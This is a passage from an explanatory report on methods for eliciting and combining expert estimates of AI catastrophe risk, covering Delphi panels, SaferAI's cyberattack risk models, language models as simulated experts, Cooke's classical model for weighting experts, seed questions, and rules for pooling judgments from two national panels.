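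The true figure could lie anywhere between these figures or above them, because the team did not ask for the joint probability. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated and that the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and also under competition if its developer had released it early to beat a rival. Different experts also rated different risks, so a sum would mix the opinions of different groups.

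The study also measured agreement, but only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. The panel rated AI users and the public as most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Consensus required 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and a minimum share to be exactly on the median (the paper gives this share as 60% in one place and 50% in another). Of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable," 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable."

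The team set no such test for severity because it wanted each expert's full spread of probabilities. On severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and three rounds of feedback did not settle the disagreement. Saeri and colleagues think Delphi can expose this disagreement but not resolve it. They add that their panelists are specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and describe the percentages as a summary of belief.

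### Filling in a causal chain

Saeri and colleagues asked for the probability of the final harm without specifying how it would happen. SaferAI instead asked experts about the steps leading to harm. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of individual steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there.

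Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage. The total damage is $50 million a year. Now suppose AI increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 25%, the success rate from 10% to 15%, and the damage per success by 10%. Because these modest increases multiply, the total rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.1, or about 2.5, to $124 million. A government can also see which increase contributes most.

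Murray and colleagues first estimated each quantity for attackers without AI, using incident reports and case studies that outside specialists reviewed. To check that the reviewing was real, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test covered only one person and twelve numbers.

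Experts then estimated how AI would change each quantity. The team defined capability through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to avoid vague phrases such as "a very capable model." An expert might be told the hardest task that a hypothetical model could reliably solve on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The expert would then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Experts answered for about five levels of difficulty so the analysts could plot risk against benchmark score.

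Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine attack models over two rounds, with superforecasters leading a discussion between rounds. Each model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. The analysts then fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers. For open-ended quantities, they used a distribution with a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the limits. With limits of 10 and 100 attackers and a best guess of 25, the mean is 35. An expert who thinks the number could be much higher than the best guess, but not much lower, therefore raises the expected damage.

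To calculate the total, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values, repeating this many times. Each product uses only one expert's distributions, so the result preserves the differences between experts without mixing one person's optimism about attackers with another's pessimism about damage.

The nine experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the hypothetical model became more capable. The team found that the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine attack models. It advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

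### Do smaller questions give better answers?

Breaking a risk into steps lets specialists assess only what they know about, and it also shows where experts disagree. If panels from two countries agree on every step except the number of attackers, their governments know what to investigate next.

But each step adds another estimate that can be wrong. Ten steps with a probability of 80% each give an overall probability of 11%, while ten at 90% give 35%. An expert who estimates 80% for each step when the true figure is 90% therefore understates the total by a factor of three. Experts must also remember that attackers who have beaten three layers of security are probably skilled, and so more likely than average to beat the fourth.

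Murray and colleagues list further drawbacks in their methodology paper. A detailed model will miss some routes to harm that an expert would have half-consciously allowed for in a single overall estimate. And if one expert imagines a phishing email at step two while another imagines a stolen password, their combined answer may not describe any possible attack.

A commenter named Fabien raised this objection under SaferAI's online summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. He thought that asking cybersecurity experts directly about yearly damage would give better estimates. Criminals might launch more attacks once they found them profitable, and defenders would spend more once they were losing money. A model that treats the number of attacks and their success as independent leaves out both reactions. He also rejected the argument that experts agree more easily on small questions. If they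 agree on every step but disagree about the total, they disagree with the organizers' model, and their agreement on the steps hides that disagreement.

Jakub Krys, a researcher at SaferAI, replied that experts asked a broad question tend to imagine different scenarios, so their answers are hard to compare. He pointed to three studies from 1988 to 1996, cited in a standard textbook, which found that breaking a question into smaller ones improved estimates. He granted that analysts might lose this gain when they multiply the parts together, and that the models' inability to represent reactions is probably their biggest weakness. His team hopes to ask both kinds of question and compare the answers, but has lacked the time and money.

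Fabien's objection matters most for catastrophes. Specialists can check the familiar steps of a ransomware attack against past cases, but nobody has a comparable list of steps for an AI system that escapes human control. The methodology paper expresses confidence that the approach will extend to loss of control, but Krys later wrote that SaferAI was pursuing a very different, more qualitative method for that risk. Murray and colleagues also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so the models probably understate risks dominated by rare, enormous events. For such risks, organizers would do well to ask experts to estimate both the individual steps and the total risk, and to report any large gap between the two as a finding.

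Two panels can disagree even on small questions. In an earlier exercise, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked two groups of cybersecurity experts the same questions about AI-assisted malware. The exercise fixed the attackers' chance of success without AI at 25%. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the two groups' estimates of the chance with AI differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with one group consistently lower. Officials who find a gap of that size between two national panels should therefore not assume that nationality caused it.

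### Panels of language models

Since human experts are scarce and slow, SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates at scale for its other attack models. *Scalable Delphi*, first released in February 2026, is the most thorough test of this idea so far. Lorenz and Fritz gave a language model five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona answered and gave reasons, another instance of the model summarized the responses anonymously, and the personas then revised their answers.

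Catastrophe estimates can't be checked against a correct answer, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on questions that do have answers. They showed a panel how often 19 AI agents had solved the tasks in Cybench and asked it to predict the success rate of a twentieth. They did the same with two other cybersecurity benchmarks. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98 for the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. On Cybench, the panels' predictions were off by less than 5 percentage points on average, compared with 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

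The panels' estimates also depended on the information they were given. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Most of the improvement from including the names came from identifying the agent being tested. The models evidently had considerable information about the relative strength of AI systems.

These results are impressive, but the task was much easier than forecasting a catastrophe because the panel could see the scores of many similar agents. The panel also answered in a single round, so the high correlations are evidence about the models' knowledge and do not show that Delphi feedback adds anything. The panelists' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

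Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they compared the panels with human experts. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 points from those of one human group, much closer than the two human groups were to each other. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were 12.8 points from the same group's. On SaferAI's ransomware questions, the models came close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged on the numbers of attackers and attempts.

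A poorly worded question caused one disagreement between the simulated and human experts. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay are charged $550,000. When asked about the size of the ransom, most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two, $165,000 per attack, while the human experts started from $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The models' recorded reasoning made it possible to find the problem, and the second run needed to fix it cost almost nothing.

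The models did worse on distant futures. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 elicitation about melting ice sheets, both models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. For 2300, the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. A question about AI catastrophe by the middle of the century also requires a long extrapolation, from fewer measurements.

### Could simulated experts represent a country?

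The results of *Scalable Delphi* give little reason to expect that a language model asked to play Chinese experts would produce a different panel from one asked to play American experts. The paper's personas, such as malware analysts, differed by profession and not by country. A government might still consider simulating national panels, because this would avoid the need for visas and translators, as well as experts' fear of contradicting their employers.

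The personas barely changed the answers. On the ransomware questions, different personas played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona played by different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. In another test, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters, and the estimates moved by only 2 or 3 points. A panel of five personas is largely one model answering five times, so when the personas converge, they draw on less independent knowledge than five people would.

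Human experts also converged in the ransomware study, but they ended much further apart than the simulated ones. Lorenz and Fritz note that language models imitating survey respondents similarly match the average answer but understate the variety of answers. They recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by differences between models. A simulated national panel might therefore match a country's average view but hide a serious split among its experts. It could also miss the average because of the training-data bias that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports.

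Each government could use a model built in its own country. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, both Chinese, did about as well as the American models on the benchmark predictions. But a difference between a Chinese and an American model's answers would reflect the two companies' training text and methods, not what engineers in a state laboratory think, let alone what they know from unpublished tests.

A rival government would also object that whoever runs a simulated panel can change a prompt, rerun it in minutes and keep the version with the preferred answer. Publishing every prompt and every run would limit this, but the government could still fairly object that none of its experts had taken part. Simulated panels are more useful before the real elicitation starts. Two governments could run their draft questions through several models, in both languages, and reword any that the models interpret differently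 before asking people to spend a month on them.

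## Weighting experts by tested performance

Once the experts have answered, the analysts must decide how much weight to give each answer. SaferAI weighted all experts equally in its cyberattack models, regardless of their records. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well. Analysts call his method the classical model. It appeals to rival governments because it weights experts by their test results rather than their rank, employer or nationality. But nobody can test an expert on AI catastrophes.

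### Sorting true values into four bins

The test consists of seed questions about quantities in the experts' own field. The analysts know the true values, or soon will, but the experts do not. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a food poisoning study, in which 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the true number was 200).

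For each seed question, an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall in the bins with frequencies p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst calculates the share that fell in each bin, s. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions (N = 10).

| | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th |
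|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected (p) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Expert A (s) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expert B (s) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Expert A's ranges missed two of the ten true values. Expert B's missed six, although B had claimed only a 10% chance of missing each one.

The analyst measures the gap between s and p with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

I(s,p) = Σ s ln(s/p)

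The sum runs over the four bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if s equals p and grows as they move apart. For Expert A, the two outer bins contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.139 and the two inner bins contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094, for a total of 0.044. The same calculation for Expert B gives 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.751.

A given divergence is much less likely to be bad luck over a hundred questions than over ten, so the analyst multiplies the divergence by 2N. This gives 0.89 for Expert A and 15.0 for Expert B. The 2 puts the result on the scale of the chi-square distribution, so the analyst can use a standard table to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a number at least this large through luck alone. The analyst uses the table for three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely.

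That probability is the calibration score. Expert A scores about 0.83 and Expert B about 0.002. A perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as B only about once in 550 attempts.

An expert's calibration score in the Classical Model cannot exceed 0.83 on ten questions, because a perfect score requires 5% of the true values to fall in each outer bin, and 5% of ten is half a question. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that a perfect score requires at least 20 questions. They also warn that the chi-square table is only a rough guide for ten questions, and they advise against reading much into differences between scores that are both above 0.05. In one of their examples, two experts give the same outer limits on all ten questions and differ only in four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83,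 because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it.

### From scores to weights

An expert can get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges. If the ranges for ten questions contained every true value, with half of those values above the expert's medians and half below, the expert would score 0.55. Cooke therefore added an information score, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability on a small part of the possible range.

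For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability in each of the expert's bins and r is that bin's share of the interval's width. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole interval scores zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score in this example. A narrower range raises the score even if it misses the true value. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

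An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, divided by the sum of these products across the panel. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, pools the remaining experts' distributions by weight, and scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off that gives the pool the best score. The cut-off also encourages experts to be honest, since over a long run of questions they maximize their expected score by stating what they really believe.

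Calibration scores often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands within a panel, while information scores usually differ by a factor of a few, so calibration largely determines the weights. Suppose Expert B's ranges usually miss the true value but are narrower than Expert A's, giving B an information score of 2 against A's 1. Multiplying each expert's calibration and information scores gives 0.83 for A and about 0.004 for B, so A gets 99.6% of the weight and B gets 0.4%. With a cut-off of 0.05, B gets nothing.

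### Does the weighting improve the answer?

Most experts do poorly on the test. Cooke and his coauthors report that about three quarters of 530 experts, in 49 studies conducted after 2006, had calibration scores below 0.05. Equal weighting, which gives every expert the same weight, works better than one might expect from these scores, because averaging many narrow ranges centered on different values produces a wide one.

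In an early comparison of 45 studies, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes two flaws in this result. The comparison measured success with Cooke's own formula, and it scored the pools on the same seed questions that had determined the weights. Reusing the questions favors performance weighting, because the experts who did well on them had already been given more weight.

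Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, avoided using the same questions to set the weights and to test them. In each of 33 studies conducted after 2006, they calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and scored the pools on the other 20%. They repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten seed questions). Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be 0.001. The later update by Cooke and colleagues raised the count to 42 of 49.

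This is good evidence, although Cooke is an author of both analyses and both use his measure. On the withheld questions in the 49 studies, the performance-weighted pools had a mean calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for the equally weighted ones, but they scored better overall because their narrower ranges made them much more informative. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade, since even a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. A government worried about catastrophe might disagree, because a range that is too narrow could lead it to dismiss a catastrophic outcome.

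Performance weighting also improved the central estimates slightly. Cooke and colleagues report that the median of an equally weighted pool was typically about 13% further from the true value than the median of a performance-weighted pool.

### Clemen's question and the replies

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weighting would keep its advantage over equal weighting on questions not used to set the weights. He withheld one seed question at a time from 14 studies, recalculated the weights and scored the resulting prediction for that question. Performance weighting did better in nine studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, used the same technique on a larger set. The classical model scored considerably lower on the withheld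 questions and no longer clearly beat equal weighting, though both methods beat the best single expert. Lin and Cheng doubted that the gain justified the work of writing seed questions.

Colson and Cooke reply that withholding one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If one of the tails is withheld, the first expert has done better on the other nine tosses and gets four times the weight. The pooled chance of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which leaves 32% for the withheld tail. A withheld head also gets 32%, so the weighted pool does worse on every toss than equal weighting, which would give 50%.

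Withholding one seed question at a time does bias the comparison, but it does so because a single question can change the weights so much. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Their approach reduces the bias but leaves only two questions for scoring when a study has ten. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) reports that a Bayesian rival to the classical model usually scored higher on the older studies, but that comparison also withheld one question at a time.

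Another objection is that differences between experts on ten or fifteen questions may be luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each seed question among imaginary experts, which removed any consistent differences in skill. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If real experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are evidently better than others across a set of seed questions, although Cooke and colleagues expect that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

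Ten questions are enough to expose someone like Expert B but too few to separate two fairly good experts. Yet the formula gives an expert who scores 0.83 about twice the weight of an equally informative one who scores 0.39. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection by the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. It also notes that equal weighting avoids this uncertainty.

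Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, tried the classical model on an elicitation that followed the IDEA protocol. Fifty-eight experts in eight groups answered 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. For the typical group, most forms of performance weighting had the same calibration score as equal weighting, 0.36. The versions that worked best raised the information score from 1.14 to about 1.6. Hemming and colleagues call this a modest improvement and stress that it is not guaranteed in other cases. They also scored the pooled judgements on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which biases the comparison in favor of performance weighting.

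Some of the same experts did better than their group's pooled answer, but years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings did not predict which ones. This is a good reason to test experts, since a ministry that fills a national panel with its most eminent scientists cannot assume that they are also its best judges of uncertainty.

### Finding seed questions for AI

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they concern the future or the past and whether they come from the same field as the main question or a neighboring one. They recommend at least 15 questions for a typical one-day workshop. The table gives invented examples for AI.

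| Type of seed question | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Future, same field | Losses from AI-enabled fraud that a police force will report for the next six months | Analysts must wait for the answer |
| Past, same field | AI-related incidents counted in a government report not yet published | Some panelists may have seen a draft |
| Future, neighboring field | Software flaws that a public database will record next quarter | May require different knowledge |
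| Past, neighboring field | Infections acquired in a country's laboratories in 2015 | Panelists working remotely may look it up |

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about the future in the same field, and consider questions about the past in a neighboring field a last resort. They note that an analyst could treat a question about a province's salmonella cases as coming from a neighboring field if the main question concerned the national total. By that standard, even a question about losses from fraud may come from a neighboring field if the main question is about a catastrophe. Hemming and colleagues say nobody knows how distant a seed question can be before it stops predicting performance on the main question.

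Short-term questions about AI are plentiful because the field changes quickly, whereas Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the reef that would resolve within three to six months. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament run from December 2018 to December 2019 by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress. Participants made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. The group's average Brier score on the questions that had resolved was 0.146. This score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so perfect foresight would score 0 and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, since nobody can test forecasters directly on the arrival of human-level AI. The monthly LEAP forecasts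 could supply more questions of this kind.

A harder problem is that analysts have used the classical model almost entirely for quantities, while the main question, "Will AI kill at least 10% of the world's population by 2050?", has a yes-or-no answer. Hanea and Nane say that a version for such questions exists but needs many more seed questions, and that few studies have used it. They also say that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the main question, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Each yes-or-no question provides little information. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), which simulates tournaments between forecasters of known ability, finds that 100 such questions are too few to reliably reveal differences in long-term accuracy.

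If governments turned the main question into a quantity by asking how many people AI will kill by 2050, the format would hide the disagreement they want to understand. An expert who sees a 3% chance that a tenth of humanity will die and an expert who sees a 0.01% chance could give the same three percentiles, because that death toll is above the 95th percentile for both.

The classical model is better suited to the steps of a causal chain. SaferAI's cybersecurity experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and analysts could write seed questions about the recent values of these quantities.

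### Fifteen questions or one?

The chi-square calculation assumes that the seed questions are independent, but their answers can share a common cause. If a wave of political violence takes everyone by surprise, for example, the true values for eight regions may all exceed the experts' medians, and the calculation then counts one error as eight. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated such links and found that they caused up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts to score below 0.05, when only 5% should.

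Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three published studies carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the figure depends on how one models the dependence between questions. Adding similar questions soon stops helping. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions carries at most as much information as about 15 independent ones.

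Seed questions about AI are likely to have this problem because many of them depend on how fast the technology advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives an example from the institute's 2022 tournament. Participants forecast AI results on three benchmarks and the year AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

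| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress in all four cases. Anyone who believed that AI would improve quickly would have done well on all four, so as seed questions they would mostly test that one belief. Analysts could reduce this problem by adding questions whose answers depend on other causes, such as how quickly companies repair software flaws or how often laboratories report accidents. Calleo also offers a corrected calibration score, which restores the score's meaning as a probability but did not make the pooled forecasts more accurate in the simulations.

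### From short-term skill to rare events

Even independent seed questions would reveal little about how well an expert judges rare events. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that no true value will exceed the stated 95th percentiles. An expert whose upper limits are too low, so that 15% of true values exceed them instead of 5%, still has a 20% chance of the same result. The test is weak at the 5% level and weaker still for a catastrophe that an expert considers 1% likely.

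People also find small probabilities hard to express. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of roughly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. An expert who gives excellent ranges for benchmark scores could still be vulnerable to this effect.

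The best direct evidence on whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term risks comes from the 2022 tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute designed partly to answer this question. Its 169 participants forecast both short-term events and risks to humanity up to 2100. Once 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, the institute compared participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants viewed the danger from AI much as the others did.

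If experts' accuracy on the seed questions is unrelated to their risk estimates, weighting by accuracy should leave the pooled estimate roughly unchanged. The estimate would also be less stable, because it would depend on fewer people. A government could not use these results to argue that the worried experts or the skeptical ones deserve more trust.

However, the 38 questions were a weak test of forecasting skill. They covered renewable energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued, so they did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that always predicted no change. Superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical accuracy overall, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations. The test could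 therefore have missed a real link between skill and views on long-term risk.

Weighting by the AI questions alone, however, would raise the pooled estimate, because domain experts did better on them and also tended to rate the risk from AI higher. Across the four outcomes in the table, domain experts gave an average of 24.6% to what happened, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. But four closely linked questions are weak evidence for weighting experts this way. Predicting whether a model will pass a mathematics exam also differs from predicting whether people will lose control of it, because loss of control also depends on how companies and governments respond. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead, which is still much shorter than the decades involved in most questions about catastrophe.

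The tournament supports combining forecasts more strongly than it supports choosing between forecasters. The participants' median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, several times the accuracy gap between the groups.

### Language, data and inside knowledge

Seed questions can favor one country's experts without anyone intending it. Suppose analysts write 15 questions in English and take the answers from American crime statistics, English-language benchmarks and the filings of companies listed in New York. A Chinese engineer who knows as much about AI as an American one has to think about unfamiliar institutions in a second language. Nobody appears to have measured how much this changes scores in the classical model. Hanea and Nane warn that framing a question in an unfamiliar way, such as asking for a quantity that experts normally express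 as a ratio, greatly increases the mental effort of answering it.

In principle, experts can protect their weight by giving wider ranges when they know less. An engineer who did this would keep a good calibration score and lose only some informativeness, which might halve the weight. One who misjudged how unfamiliar the setting was could lose nearly all of it, like Expert B. The loss therefore depends on whether experts recognize the limits of their knowledge in a foreign setting, which is reasonable to test but is not the same as knowledge of AI.

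Inside knowledge can also bias the scores. A seed question works only if nobody on the panel knows the answer, and staff at a leading AI company may already know how its next model scores on a benchmark. Staff who know this would give a very narrow range around the right value and raise both their scores without being better judges of uncertainty. Since a few countries are home to most of the leading companies, this would also favor those countries' panels. LEAP members can skip such questions, but Colson and Cooke explain that when an expert skips questions in the classical model, the standard software reduces the statistical power of every expert's calibration score to match that of the expert who answered the fewest.

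Two governments could limit these problems by each proposing half of the seed questions and having translators and a few experts from both sides test them. Those experts could not then sit on either panel. The analysts could also publish each panel's scores on each country's questions separately. If both panels did much better on their own country's questions, the scores would partly reflect familiarity, and neither government should accept weights based on them.

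### When one country gets nearly all the weight

The classical model often gives almost all the weight to one or two experts. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalyzed, one of the 15 experts got 98.2% of the weight, although all 15 had calibration scores below 0.001. On a joint panel, those one or two experts could easily come from the same country.

Under performance weighting, the joint estimate could vary by a factor of 14 depending on which country's experts did better on questions about fraud and benchmarks. The earlier medians were 6% for Country A's panel and 0.3% for Country B's, so weighting the countries equally gives an average of 3.15%. The average is 5.9% if Country A's experts get 98% of the weight, and 0.4% if Country B's do.

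The country whose experts get the most weight may depend on which seed questions are asked. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 elicitation on ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and seven of those eight got all of the weight in some recalculations and none in others. A government whose experts got little or no weight could reasonably suspect that changing three questions would have reversed the outcome.

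Hanea and Nane, who support the method, argue in reply that an expert with no weight still contributes, because every expert's answers help to set the range of possible values for each question. When they removed one such expert from another ice-sheet study, the pool's calibration score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. They also describe Cooke's idea of rational consensus, in which all parties commit to a scientific method of combining the answers before they see the results. That commitment would stop a government from choosing the weighting rule that suits it. But the argument about the range of possible values will probably do little to help a minister explain why none of the country's experts had any weight in the final figure.

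Analysts can make such an outcome less likely by letting every expert keep some weight instead of searching for the best cut-off. In Calleo's simulated panels of eight experts, this spread the weight over the equivalent of about three or four people, compared with fewer than two when the analyst optimized the cut-off. Forecast errors on new questions were also 16% to 19% lower than with equal weighting, while an optimized cut-off gave results ranging from 6% better than equal weighting to 1% worse. However, in Colson and Cooke's studies of real experts, optimization usually improved the pool's score on the seed questions themselves.

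A stricter safeguard is to apply performance weights only within each national panel and then give each panel half the total weight. Experts' scores on the seed questions would then affect their influence within their own panel, but not the balance between the two countries. However, a panel of badly calibrated experts would still get half the weight. If everyone on a panel scored very poorly, the analysts could at least weight its members equally, which Hanea and Nane think is usually better in such cases.

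The governments could also use the seed questions to check the pooled answer without basing any weights on them. Hemming and colleagues see this as the main benefit of seed questions, because they can show whether an equally weighted pool is good enough. If a pool that gave both countries equal influence were well calibrated on the seed questions, neither government would have much reason to demand more weight for its own experts. If the pool did badly, both would know not to rely on its ranges even for short-term quantities, let alone for a catastrophe in 2050.

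## Rules for combining judgments from several national panels

Giving each country half of the total weight determines how much influence its experts have, but the analysts still need a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probabilities into one. The usual rules can give very different results for the same answers.

In an invented example, Country A has a panel of ten experts who all put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, and Country B has a panel of forty who all put it at 0.5%. As before, a catastrophe means that AI causes the death of at least 10% of the world's population by 2050. Experts within a real panel would also disagree with each other, but the example leaves that out to show how each rule handles disagreement between countries.

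### Five ways to combine the same answers

The linear pool is a weighted average. If expert *i* gives the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If ten experts in one country give an average estimate of 10% and forty in another give an average of 0.5%, weighting all fifty experts equally produces a combined estimate of (10 × 10% + 40 × 0.5%)/50 = 2.4%. Weighting the two countries equally raises it to (10% + 0.5%)/2 = 5.25%.

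The median is the middle answer in sorted order. With fifty experts it is 0.5%, because the 25th and 26th answers are both 0.5%. If each country supplies one answer, the median is the midpoint of the two, 5.25%.

The geometric mean of odds works with odds, o = p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. The analyst averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back:

ln O = w₁ ln o₁ + w₂ ln o₂ + … + wₙ ln oₙ, and P = O/(1 + O)

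Country A's experts give odds of 1 to 9 and Country B's give 1 to 199. If the countries count equally, the pooled odds are 1 to √(9 × 199), or about 1 to 42, which is a probability of 2.3%. If the experts count equally, the odds are about 1 to 107, or 0.9%.

These figures are lower than the linear ones because high answers dominate an ordinary average. If all of Country B's experts had said zero, the linear pool that weights all fifty experts equally would have fallen only from 2.4% to 2%. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so lowering an answer from 0.5% to 0.05% shifts it about as much as raising that answer to 5%.

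Some forecasters then extremize the result, moving it further from 50%. They raise the pooled odds *O* to a power *a* greater than 1, so that the final probability is *P* = *O*ᵃ/(1 + *O*ᵃ). They do this because experts may have different evidence. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine climate experts who each use private information to reach 90% from a much lower starting point. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group's probability should exceed 90%. *Aggregating forecasts* describes a study by Satopää and colleagues, who estimated *a* from forecasting data. Their rule had better Brier scores than the mean, the median and two more complicated formulas.

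| Rule | All 50 experts count equally | Both countries count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.4% | 5.25% |
| Median | 0.5% | 5.25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| The same, extremized with a = 1.5 | 0.09% | 0.36% |

Even without extremizing, the highest figure is more than ten times the lowest, so two governments that choose a pooling rule after seeing the answers could also be choosing the policy. The $50 billion safety rule in the earlier example was worth having if the risk exceeded 1%. It passes that test under either version of the linear pool. If all fifty experts count equally, it fails under the median and narrowly fails under the geometric mean.

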